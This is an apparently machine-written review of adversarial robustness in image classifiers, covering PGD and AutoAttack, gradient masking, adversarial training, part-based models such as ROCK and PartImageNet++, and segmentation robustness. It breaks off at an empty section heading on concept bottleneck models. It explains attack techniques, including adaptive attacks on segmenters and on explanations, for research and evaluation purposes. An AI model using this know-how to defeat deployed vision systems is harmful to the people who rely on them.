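# Concept-based and segmentation-based explanations and the robustness of image classifiers

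## How image classifiers are fooled and how their decisions are explained

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, called classes. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations with millions of adjustable weights. Training on labelled pictures sets these weights. The network computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Researchers often use two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The usual version of ImageNet contains about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

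Image classifiers have two well-known weaknesses. Changes to an image too slight for a person to notice can make them give a wrong answer, and nobody can tell from their weights why they give the answers they do. Some methods address the second weakness by explaining a decision in terms people use, such as the wing of a bird, a region of the picture, or the property "striped". A classifier may compute its answer from such terms, or a separate method may supply them afterwards. A classifier that has to find a wing and a beak before it answers "gull" may also be harder to fool, but that depends a good deal on what counts as fooling and how one checks an explanation.

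### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, give the condition formally. Let $x$ be the image as a list of numbers, $y$ its correct class and $f(x)_c$ the score of class $c$. A change $\delta$ succeeds if

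$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

The first half requires a wrong prediction. The second caps the size of the change, and $p$ sets how that size is measured. Most work uses $p=\infty$, where the size is the largest change to any single number in the image. A digital image stores red, green and blue values from 0 to 255 for each pixel, and researchers divide these by 255. A budget of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ therefore lets each colour value change by at most 8 in either direction, so a mid-grey value of 128 stays between 120 and 136. The usual budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. With $p=2$, the cap applies instead to the Euclidean length of the whole change.

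Such small changes are enough because there are so many of them. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If a class score were a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights $w_i$, an attacker who changed each number by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign would raise the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. With so many numbers, this total could be large even if each change were invisible. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in 2015. Real networks are not weighted sums, but for small changes to the input they often behave enough like one for the argument to apply.

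Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to find the pushes. It starts from a loss $L$, a number that is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability, and computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then repeats

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta),\,y)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ (the projection) clips any value that has strayed beyond the budget. The attacker needs the model's weights for this, and most evaluations assume that the attacker has them.

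### Why measured robustness is so often too high

Clean accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Ideally, robust accuracy would account for every change the attacker is allowed to make, but Croce and colleagues explain that computing this exactly is NP-hard (intractable in practice), even for single-layer networks. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images on which it fails. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might have succeeded on some of those images.

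A classifier's accuracy can be several percentage points lower under a strong attack than under a decent one. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a ResNet-101, a common type of network, that keeps 46.5% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack on the same images. AutoAttack, the usual test, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to get misclassified. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, the third looks for the smallest change that flips the answer, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), when Croce and Hein, who designed AutoAttack, tried it on 49 published defences, robust accuracy fell below the originally reported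 figure in all but one case, and by more than 30 percentage points in eight.

Many of the inflated figures come from gradient masking. A defence masks gradients when it makes them zero, random or uninformative, so that PGD fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. One entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench replaces the network's usual activation function with one that keeps only the few largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the output jump as the input changes. Its accuracy is 18.5% under AutoAttack and falls to 7.4% when the random search is restarted 30 times.

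The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence. An example from the same leaderboard shows why even AutoAttack cannot replace it. MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, appeared to raise one model's robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%. An attack that used a smooth approximation of the add-on to compute gradients then reduced the figure to 68.94%, about two points below the model's robust accuracy without MeanSparse.

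Croce and colleagues exclude a model from their leaderboard if its prediction involves zero gradients, random steps or an optimisation loop, because these features tend to defeat standard attacks without removing the weakness. A part-based or concept-based classifier that divides the image into regions and passes on only hard labels ("this is wing, this is not") has zero gradients at that step, so resistance to PGD alone is weak evidence that it is robust.

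### Defences that train or certify

Adversarial training is the defence that has held up best. It trains the model on adversarial examples made against it during training:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i).$$

The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, which a few steps of PGD solve approximately. The outer minimization adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the resulting images. Because every training step includes an attack, adversarial training takes more compute than ordinary training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 3 to 30 times as much.

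TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits the goal in two. Its loss is

$$L(f(x),\,y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term trains the model to classify the clean image correctly. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, to penalise any change in the prediction within the perturbation budget, whether or not the prediction is correct. The weight of this penalty is $\beta$. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the original PGD training recipe has 44.04% robust and 87.14% clean accuracy, while TRADES, with the same architecture and almost the same budget, has 53.08% and 84.92%. The current leader has 73.71% robust accuracy and was trained using 300 million synthetic images.

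Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee instead of a record of failed attacks. It adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image and returns the class that wins most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winner has probability at least $p_A$ and every other class at most $p_B$, no change shorter than

$$R = \tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

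can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This $R$ is the certified radius. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$ it comes to about 1.16. But the radius is a Euclidean length, and a change that moves every value of an ImageNet picture by 4/255 has length of about 6.1. The certificate is sound (up to a small chance of error in estimating the probabilities) and covers only a sliver of what the usual ImageNet attack may do.

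### The yardstick on ImageNet

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists an adversarially trained Swin-L, a large transformer, as the most robust ImageNet classifier. Its accuracy is 78.62% on clean images and 59.68% under attack with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The runner-up reaches 59.56% under attack, a difference of six images in a test of 5,000. An ordinary ResNet-50 has 76.52% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack.

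*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The highest robust accuracy in the public tables is about 60%. Wang and colleagues report 71.0% under AutoAttack, with 83.9% clean accuracy, for a billion-parameter network trained adversarially on web-scale data, with about five billion samples shown during training. They followed the leaderboard's protocol, but they measured the result themselves and the public tables do not include it.

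A small lead over either of the following scores means little. Reznik and colleagues give 62.3% for the runner-up, Swin-L, on a sample of 1,000 images. Bunzel names a different leader, a Swin-L with MeanSparse, with 62.12% under AutoAttack. The RobustBench tables list that same model at 58.92%.

Making a classifier robust also usually lowers its accuracy on clean images. The 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models that Bunzel compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate. A parts-based or concept-based classifier that was robust without losing clean accuracy would achieve something that adversarial training rarely has.

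### Three kinds of robustness

Papers often call a classifier "robust" without saying what it is robust against. The perturbations discussed so far are adversarial, meaning that an attacker searches for the most damaging change within a size limit. Common corruptions, such as blur, fog, sensor noise or heavy compression, occur without an attacker. Benchmarks apply them at several strengths and average the accuracy. These changes are often plainly visible and far larger than a 4/255 perturbation.

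A model can be robust to image corruptions but not to adversarial attacks, or the reverse. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, the ordinary ResNet-50 in the RobustBench tables scores 39.48%, and an adversarially trained network of a wider design scores 36.09%. Under attack, they score 0% and about 38%. The effect of adversarial training on robustness to corruptions varies with the type of corruption. On CIFAR-10, it helps on average over all corruptions, but in dense fog an ordinary network scored 74.4% and three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Scale and varied training data greatly improve robustness to corruptions, even without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a failure rate on corrupted ImageNet pictures of 39.3% for a ResNet-50 and 9.6% for DINOv2-G, a large network trained on 142 million unlabelled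 pictures.

A classifier can also be fooled by an unaltered image if it relies on a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not in general. In Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, 95% of the water birds in the training set appear against water, and 95% of the land birds against land. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the training images right but every water bird on land wrong. Average accuracy hides this, so the usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. Limiting pixel changes doesn't prevent these errors, because the misleading background is part of the original image.

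None of these measures shows whether a classifier draws the line between categories where people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with a generator of artificial images, which they steered until two adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures. Each of four strong models matched individual choices in 48.6% to 51.3% of cases, compared with 85.0% to 86.8% for the majority of the other participants. The models' average had to be 50%, because the two models in a pair always gave opposite answers and one of them therefore agreed with any given person. The result does show that none of the four matched people much better than its rivals. Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a more informative comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed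 with each other 81.3% of the time. This suggests that a classifier can be stable under small perturbations without dividing categories as people do.

### Kinds of explanation

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a bird on a beach "gull". A saliency map scores how much each pixel or region contributed to that prediction, using, for example, gradients or the effect of covering parts of the picture. Many methods score superpixels, which are small connected patches of similar pixels, because single pixels mean little to a viewer. Explanations by part or region also name the patches. They rely on segmentation, which divides an image into regions. Part segmentation also labels each pixel with a part, such as beak, wing or leg.

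A concept is a property people can name, such as "has a hooked beak", that a model predicts or that a researcher looks for in the model's internal values. A prototype is a stored patch of a training image, used in explanations of the form "this beak looks like that beak". Activation visualisation explains a unit of the network rather than a particular photograph. It uses a synthesised picture, or one selected from a collection, to show what strongly activates the unit, such as curved yellow shapes.

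These forms of explanation can be produced after the prediction or built into it. A post-hoc method explains a trained model. The classifier has already computed "gull", and a separate computation then produces the map or the concept scores. Since the prediction does not depend on the explanation, the explanation may not match how the model made it. In a model with a built-in explanation, the class score is a function of the parts, concepts or prototypes. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, first predicts concepts and then computes the class from them alone. But the concept scores still come from an ordinary network that can be fooled, and the score for "has a hooked beak" may in fact respond to sand.

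### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computed, regardless of whether the explanation looks sensible. The common checks for saliency maps are the deletion and insertion tests, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed in 2018. The deletion test removes pixels from highest score to lowest and records the probability of the predicted class as it falls. If the map gives the decisive pixels the highest scores, the probability falls steeply and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores pixels in the same order, and a large area indicates a better map.

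As an invented example, suppose we remove a quarter of the picture at a time, in the order given by a map of the gull, and the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The area under this curve is about 0.23. If a random order gives 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05, the area is about 0.54, so the map does much better than chance.

The standard objection to these tests is that a photograph with a grey hole in it is unlike anything in the training data. The probability may drop because the image is unfamiliar to the network rather than because the evidence is gone, and the ranking of two methods can change depending on whether the hole is filled with grey, black or blur. The tests also measure only how well an explanation agrees with the model. If a classifier recognises water birds by the water, a faithful map highlights the water and should score well.

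### Attacks on predictions and on explanations

When a classifier comes with an explanation, an attacker can target the prediction, the explanation or both. An explanation attack changes the input, the model or the reference data to make the explanation misleading, and it may or may not change the prediction. The table shows the four combinations for the gull photograph, again as an invented case.

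| | The explanation stays the same | The explanation changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The prediction stays the same** | The altered photograph still gets "gull", and the map still marks the head and beak. The attack has failed. | The label is still "gull", but the map now marks an empty patch of sand. |
| **The prediction changes** | The label becomes "albatross", while the map still marks the head and beak. | The label becomes "container ship", and the map moves to the horizon. |

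Ordinary adversarial examples constrain only the prediction, so they can land in either cell of the bottom row. The bottom right is better for a defender, because a map that marks the horizon may reveal the attack. In the bottom left, the map marks the bird, as it should, so checking it gives a person reason to trust the wrong prediction. In the top right, accuracy does not suffer, so measuring robust accuracy would not detect the attack. The attack deceives someone who relies on the map, perhaps an auditor who concludes that a sound classifier bases its decisions on the sand.

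## Part-based classifiers that segment an object before naming it

In 1987 the psychologist Irving Biederman proposed that people recognise an object by dividing it into its main components and working out how they fit together. According to this theory, called recognition-by-components, a person who sees a head, a body, two wings and two legs in the right arrangement knows that the object is a bird without attending to its feathers. Some computer vision programs once took a similar approach, matching templates to candidate parts and using a statistical model to judge their arrangement. Neural networks trained only on class labels then became more accurate than these programs, and most researchers stopped using parts.

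A network trained only on class labels can use any pattern that separates the classes, including fine textures that a small perturbation easily changes. For this reason, two research groups returned to part-based classifiers in 2022. They hoped that a network that has to outline a wing would rely on the wing's shape. The shape extends over thousands of pixels, so a change of 8/255 per colour value should not easily disturb it. But the part finder is also a neural network, and an attacker can try to make it label a wing as a fin.

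### A segmenter followed by a tiny classifier

Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2023), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, built a model with two stages. The first stage is a segmenter, a standard network called DeepLabv3+ built on a ResNet-50. It takes the photograph and gives every pixel a score for each of $K$ object parts and for the background. The resulting stack of $K+1$ score maps is the mask. The second stage is a tiny classifier that computes the class from the mask and never sees the photograph:

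$$f(x) = f_{\text{cls}}\big(f_{\text{seg}}(x)\big).$$

The whole model has 26.7 million weights, compared with 25.6 million for an ordinary ResNet-50, so size gives it little advantage. The mask contains graded scores rather than hard labels, and every step is differentiable. Ordinary adversarial training therefore works on the model, and an attacker can compute useful gradients through both stages.

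The two main variants differ in how they compress the mask. The downsampled model first converts the scores at each pixel into numbers between 0 and 1. Without this step, an attacker could give a few pixels scores large enough to outweigh all the others. The model then averages each part's map down to a 4 by 4 grid and passes the grids to a three-layer network.

The bounding-box model reduces each part to five numbers: a confidence score, the two coordinates of the part's centre and its spread in each direction. Let $p_i(h)$ be the fraction of part $i$ that lies in row $h$ of the image. The vertical centre and spread are then

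$$c_i = \sum_h p_i(h)\,h, \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \sum_h p_i(h)\,(h-c_i)^2,$$

and the horizontal ones follow in the same way from the columns. If a gull's head lay half in row 2 and half in row 3, its centre would be 2.5 and its spread 0.5. A small network computes the class from these $5K$ numbers.

Training combines two losses, one for the class and one for the part label of every pixel:

$$L = (1-c_{\text{seg}})\,L_{\text{cls}} + c_{\text{seg}}\,L_{\text{seg}}.$$

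The weight $c_{\text{seg}}$ lies between 0 and 1. In adversarial training, PGD perturbs the image to increase only the classification loss. The model is then trained with both losses on the perturbed image, so the segmenter is also trained on attacked images.

### Results on Part-ImageNet

The main test uses Part-ImageNet, a set of 24,095 ImageNet photographs in which annotators outlined two to five parts of each object. Its 158 original classes form 11 broad groups, such as quadruped, biped and reptile, and the model has to name only the group. Sitawarin and colleagues measured robust accuracy using AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 8/255.

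| Training | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ResNet-50 | 74.7 | 37.7 |
| PGD | Downsampled part model | 85.6 | 39.4 |
| PGD | Bounding-box part model | 86.5 | 39.2 |
| TRADES | ResNet-50 | 90.6 | 7.7 |
| TRADES | Downsampled part model | 90.9 | 19.8 |
| TRADES | Bounding-box part model | 90.8 | 24.1 |

With PGD training, the part models gain about 11 points of clean accuracy and less than 2 points of robust accuracy. With TRADES, the researchers picked models with nearly equal clean accuracy, so the part models' advantage appears in robust accuracy instead. Results on two smaller tasks look similar. In telling people from vehicles in street scenes, robust accuracy rises by at most 1.8 points with PGD training and by about 10 points with TRADES.

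Segmenting parts does not provide any of this robustness by itself. Without adversarial training, both part models score above 95% on clean images but 0.0% under attack. The ResNet-50 scores 92.9% on clean images and also falls to 0.0% under attack.

The 16-point gap under TRADES occurs in only one part of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, where the ResNet-50 has almost no robustness left. At about 85.4% clean accuracy, the ResNet-50 has 27.5% robust accuracy and the bounding-box model has 39.0%, a gap of 11.5 points. At 83.4% clean accuracy, the downsampled model leads by 6.8 points. The part models are better along the whole curve, but the two kinds of model differ by only about two points in their highest robust accuracy.

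TRADES also seems to work poorly for the ResNet-50. Its TRADES version has 74.4% clean accuracy and 30.5% robust accuracy, which is seven points less robust accuracy than the PGD version has at 74.7% clean accuracy. The part models show no such drop, likely in part because their TRADES loss computes the segmentation term on the attacked image. Even when the penalty weight $\beta$ is as low as 0.1, the part model gets a strong adversarial training signal from every pixel, while the ResNet-50 gets only the small penalty. Some of the gap between the models may therefore come from how much adversarial training each received rather than from the use of parts.

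### Attacks aimed at the segmenter

An attack on the final class might miss a weakness in the middle of the model, so Sitawarin and colleagues also attacked the segmenter. They first used PGD to maximise a mixture of the classification and segmentation losses, but this made the attack weaker. Damaging the mask does not help the attack if the model still predicts the right class. Accuracy under attack on the downsampled model was 45.4% when PGD maximised only the classification loss, 50.4% with an equal mixture and 57.5% when the segmentation loss had 90% of the weight.

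They then split the attack into two stages. The first pushed the segmenter towards a chosen wrong mask, such as that of an object from another class, and the second started from the resulting image and attacked the class prediction. The best version reduced the bounding-box model's accuracy to 43.3%, compared with 45.7% for plain PGD and 39.2% for AutoAttack. No attack they designed for the segmenter beat AutoAttack.

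Other checks suggest that the gradients are informative. Robust accuracy falls to between 0% and 2% when the perturbation budget grows to 32/255, as it should if PGD works. Under RayS, a gradient-free search that uses only the predicted label, the downsampled model kept 71.0% accuracy, far more than under gradient attacks. When gradients are masked, gradient-free attacks usually lower accuracy more than gradient attacks do.

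The segmenter resists attacks because it was adversarially trained. PGD aimed at the masks cut the share of correctly labelled pixels to below 10% in a version without this training, but the share stayed above 60% with it. In the published examples, attacks that still succeed usually leave the outlines of the parts intact but change their names, so that a bird's head and body become those of a different kind of animal. The wrong mask then supports the wrong label and, on its own, would look like a sensible reason for it, though a person who compared the mask with the photograph could notice the mismatch.

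### Corruptions, backgrounds and texture

Parts also improved accuracy slightly on images that had not been adversarially attacked. For these tests, Sitawarin and colleagues trained ten copies of each model without adversarial training. On Part-ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, the ResNet-50 averaged 82.3% accuracy and the bounding-box model 85.8%. Their accuracies were 58.6% and 65.1% on pictures with objects pasted onto the background of another class, and 40.6% and 45.7% on pictures repainted in different textures.

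A natural explanation for the background result is that the segmenter has to separate the object from its surroundings. Deleting the background map before the second stage made no clear difference (64.2% against 65.1% for the downsampled model), so the tiny classifier had apparently learned to ignore it. Part models were slightly more accurate on clean pictures, and accuracy on all three tests rose with clean accuracy across models. Adversarial training did not improve accuracy on any of the three tests.

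### What the part labels contribute

The part models have a different architecture from the ResNet-50, and they also learn from outlines that are not used to train an ordinary classifier. To separate the effects of these differences, Sitawarin and colleagues trained the part-model architecture with the segmentation loss set to zero. They also tried cheaper labels. All the models in this table had PGD adversarial training.

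| Model and labels | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, class labels only | 74.7 | 37.7 |
| Part model, class labels only | 76.9 | 39.6 |
| Part model, centre point of each part | 82.6 | 39.7 |
| Part model, outline of the whole object | 83.5 | 39.2 |
| Part model, box around each part | 84.1 | 39.7 |
| Part model, outline of each part | 85.6 | 39.4 |

The centre-point row uses the bounding-box architecture, and the other part-model rows use the downsampled one. With the bounding-box architecture, part outlines raise clean accuracy from 78.1% to 86.5% but lower robust accuracy from 39.9% to 39.2%.

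The paper concludes that most of the improvement comes from the part labels. This is true of clean accuracy, where the labels add 8 to 9 points and the architecture adds 2 to 3, but not of robust accuracy under PGD training, where the architecture accounts for the whole gain of about two points. The researchers chose $c_{\text{seg}}$ to give a robust accuracy close to the baseline's, so the robust accuracies differ less than they might have. But none of the robust accuracies they report for this backbone and training set exceeds 40.0%, so they probably did not pass over a much more robust setting.

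One could reply that a model with 11 points of clean accuracy to spare can give some up for robustness, and the TRADES results suggest that it gains a lot of robustness for the accuracy it loses. The part labels may well make this tradeoff possible, but nobody has shown it directly, because the experiment without part labels used only PGD training. Training a part model with TRADES and class labels alone would show how much of the 16-point gap is due to the part labels.

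Two further results make it doubtful that the model recognises objects by their components in Biederman's sense. His theory depends on how the parts are arranged, but the downsampled model does equally well when each part's map is reduced to a single number that measures how much of the picture the part fills, not where it is. Its accuracy is then 83.9% clean and 39.9% robust, the same as for the 4 by 4 grid with the same settings. A variant whose classifier uses the segmenter's internal features instead of the mask reaches 85.7% and 39.4%, so the decision doesn't need to pass through named parts to get the benefit.

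This makes sense because each part label belongs to one class, so a pixel labelled "bird wing" already identifies the object as a bird. The segmenter in effect classifies the object once per pixel, and the second stage tallies the results. Part outlines then work mainly as a richer training signal about where the object is and what belongs to it. Whole-object outlines provide most of that signal, since they account for 6.6 of the 8.7 points that part outlines add to clean accuracy.

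*Feature Averaging* (2024) argues that gradient descent tends to blend the distinct features of a class, which leaves the network easy to attack, and that finer labels counteract this. Its theory and experiments support the idea in the settings it studies, but the results from PGD-trained part models on Part-ImageNet don't support it.

### ROCK and its judgment block

The other group followed the psychological theory more literally. In *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed ROCK, a model that uses explicit rules to check whether the parts it has found are connected correctly. For a bird, the rules link the torso to the head and the legs.

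ROCK starts with a segmentation network that labels parts on a coarse 28 by 28 grid. A judgment block then considers every candidate class in turn. For the class "bird", it looks only at bird parts, marks where each one is the likeliest label, and keeps the largest connected patch of each. Two parts count as linked if their patches touch. Each rule $r$ that holds earns a confidence $P_r$, the sum of the part scores over both patches, and the score of class $c$ is

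$$S_c = \frac{\sum_{r} N_r\, m_r\, P_r}{\sum_{r} N_r},$$

where $m_r$ is 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it doesn't, and $N_r$ counts how often the link occurs in the training images. A link that is often hidden, such as one to a cat's leg, thus counts for less. The class with the highest score wins.

The value of $m_r$ jumps between 0 and 1, which masks the gradient. *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, a later paper with the same first author, acknowledges that this step could lead to an overestimate of ROCK's robustness.

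Li, Wang and colleagues knew that plain PGD would be an inadequate test and designed five adaptive attacks. Four attack the segmentation network. One of these pushes each pixel away from its correct label, and the other three push it towards the labels of another image, towards background, or towards random labels that break the parts into fragments. The fifth leaves out the matching step and attacks the rest of the score, including the rule weights. No single attack was the strongest on all datasets, and the paper reports the lowest accuracy in each case. The team also ran AutoAttack with gradients from the strongest of the five.

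On a 125-class version of Part-ImageNet, and without adversarial training, ROCK kept 28.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5/255, a sixteenth of the usual one. A ResNet-50 kept 19.3%, and a modified ResNet-50 with the same backbone as ROCK kept 22.2%. At 1/255, the three figures were 9.2%, 3.5% and 4.8%. ROCK is harder to fool than either ResNet-50 at these budgets, but it is far from robust.

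Gradient-free attacks gave ROCK a much larger but misleading lead. On a ten-class dataset, an attack that estimates gradients from repeated queries left ROCK at 52.3% accuracy and the ResNet-50 at 10.7%, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The adaptive attacks had brought ROCK down to 8.6% with a quarter of that budget, so the query attack works badly on ROCK.

The ablation has the same problem. At 0.5/255, a segmentation model trained on whole-object outlines scored 24.9%, part outlines raised this to 27.9%, and the connection rules raised it to 30.9%. The first two models are differentiable, so PGD can attack them properly. The connection rules add the operation that obstructs PGD, so some of their three-point gain may only reflect a weaker attack. None of the five attacks replaces the connection check with a smooth approximation, although this kind of substitution exposed MeanSparse.

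Adversarial training brings ROCK closer to the two-stage models. With PGD training, its robust accuracy on the 125 classes at 8/255 is 11.8%, compared with 10.5% for the ResNet-50. With TRADES and two refinements that perturb and average the weights, ROCK reaches 17.3% and the ResNet-50 11.5%. So here too, parts add one or two points under PGD training and more under TRADES.

### Part labels for all of ImageNet

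Both groups worked with small datasets because few pictures had part labels. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed that limit. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours outlining object parts in 100 training images for each of 910 ImageNet classes, and existing outlines from Part-ImageNet cover the other 90. The researchers took part names from the Wikidata knowledge base or asked volunteers which parts mattered for recognising the object. An object with no obvious parts, such as a flatworm, counts as a single part. The dataset contains about 406,000 outlines in some 3,300 part categories.

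That still covers less than a tenth of the ImageNet training set, so the researchers trained a segmentation network on the hand-drawn outlines and used it to label the other images. Since the class of every training image is known, they ruled out impossible parts, such as a radio's button in a picture of a cat.

A two-stage model becomes unwieldy with thousands of part maps, so the paper proposes a different design, the Multi-scale Part-supervised recognition Model (MPM). MPM is an ordinary ResNet-50 with small side branches that predict the part map from the network's internal features at three resolutions. The training loss adds the errors of these predictions to the usual classification loss. The branches are discarded after training, so the deployed MPM is a plain classifier that was trained with part maps but doesn't output them to explain its predictions.

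The models had PGD adversarial training at 4/255 and faced AutoAttack on 10,000 validation images.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 baseline | 67.1 | 38.1 |
| MPM, hand-drawn part labels only | 65.5 | 33.0 |
| MPM, hand-drawn and predicted part labels | 67.8 | 39.1 |
| MPM, whole-object outlines | 67.5 | 37.3 |
| Two-stage part model | 67.3 | 38.7 |

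The best model beats the baseline by one percentage point, or about 100 images in 10,000. The sampling error on each figure is also about one point, but the error on the difference is smaller because both models were tested on the same images. A small real effect seems likely because the gain recurs in other tests. Accuracy rises from 12.6% to 13.6% under attack at 8/255, from 21.6% to 24.3% when the attack has a Euclidean limit on the change, and from 34.9% to 36.4% on corrupted images.

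The result is also fragile. Training on the hand-drawn labels alone lowered robust accuracy by five points, which Li, Liu and colleagues tentatively attribute to overfitting on the annotated images. Versions of MPM with fewer resolutions, or without the connections that pass information from coarse to fine layers, scored 36.9% to 37.1%, below the baseline that used no part labels. Five of the eight part- or object-supervised models in the paper's ImageNet comparisons did worse than the baseline. The two-stage design beat it by 0.6 points, with more than twice as many weights.

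The gain in robust accuracy under PGD training is not much smaller on ImageNet than on Part-ImageNet (1.0 points versus about 1.5), but the gain in clean accuracy drops from 11.8 points to 0.7. The large advantage under TRADES has no counterpart on ImageNet because those experiments did not use TRADES.

The most likely cause is the task. With 11 broad groups, part outlines help the network learn a good deal about what distinguishes reptiles from the other groups. But ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and nearly all of them share the same labelled parts (head, body, feet and tail). An outline labelled as a terrier's head shows where the head is, but not how it differs from the head of a similar breed, and many of the errors come from confusing similar breeds.

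The stronger baseline also leaves less to gain. Li, Liu and colleagues improved the training recipe before adding parts, and the resulting ResNet-50 already beat the best earlier one in their comparison by 1.5 points. Better general training therefore helped more than part labels did. Predicted outlines are also less accurate than hand-drawn ones, but this hardly mattered on Part-ImageNet, where 2,000 hand-labelled images plus predicted labels for the rest worked as well as a fully hand-labelled set.

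The amount of training data is a less convincing explanation. When Sitawarin and colleagues doubled their training set to 40,000 images, the part model kept its lead, with 87.1% clean and 44.5% robust accuracy, compared with 77.7% and 41.9% for the ResNet-50. But the extra images raised the ResNet-50's robust accuracy by 4.2 points, more than any kind of part label had. The most robust ImageNet classifiers reach about 60% robust accuracy with larger networks and more training, and without parts.

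Part labels also brought the model's errors only slightly closer to people's, although the psychological theory might suggest a larger effect. Li, Liu and colleagues measured how much models and people made mistakes on the same distorted images, with 0 meaning no more than chance. Adversarial training raised the score from 0.195 to 0.252, and adding part labels raised it to 0.261.

### How robust segmentation models are

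A classifier that relies on a segmenter inherits its weaknesses, and tests of segmentation models have long been too lenient. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) re-examined 22 adversarially trained models, most of them from designs with published claims of robustness. They ran ten attacks on every image at a perturbation size of 8/255 and kept the most damaging result.

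Models trained on half clean and half attacked images labelled at most 0.51% of pixels correctly under attack, and usually almost none. Models trained only on attacked images did better, but much of their apparent robustness came from background pixels, which make up 74% of one of the two datasets. On that dataset, one model labelled 46% of all pixels correctly under attack but only 9% of object pixels.

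The most robust models in the study had a subtler fault, in that attacks erased small objects from their segmentation masks. A common segmentation score divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover. For one of these models, attacks lowered this score from 72% to 33% when it was pooled over all images for each class, and from 74% to 13% when it was averaged image by image. The pooled score fell less because pooling gives large objects most of the weight. In one example, a small bird disappears from the mask while a large bird remains.

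These findings don't overturn the robust accuracies of the two-stage part models, because their segmenters learned only from attacked images and AutoAttack targeted the final class directly, regardless of its effect on the mask. But they do raise doubts about the masks. Sitawarin and colleagues report that about 70% of pixels keep the right label under attack, but this kind of measure hides the loss of small regions such as a beak or a foot. An attack could remove one from the mask with little effect on the score, and a person who relied on the mask to check the answer would miss a part that matters.

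The consequences are more serious for ROCK, because its rules fail when a part disappears or breaks up, and because four of the five adaptive attacks used to test it derive from an older method called DAG. Halmosi and colleagues tried ten attacks, including DAG, on two segmentation models trained only on attacked street scenes. DAG alone had no effect, but the ten together cut one model's image-by-image score from 33% to 16% and the other's from 33% to 22%. Li, Wang and colleagues strengthened DAG before testing ROCK with it and also used AutoAttack, so their tests were better than this comparison suggests. Still, the segmentation attacks that did the most damage to such models came after ROCK.

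Researchers have not settled how many attacks are enough. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) found that, with some exceptions, segmentation models' performance under PGD correlates strongly with their performance under two adaptations of it, so running all three attacks may add little. The ten attacks used by Halmosi and colleagues were more varied, and the most effective one depended on the model and the image. New attacks continue to appear, such as *TsallisPGD* (2026), which adapts the weighting of the gradients during the attack.

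## Concept bottleneck models under attack

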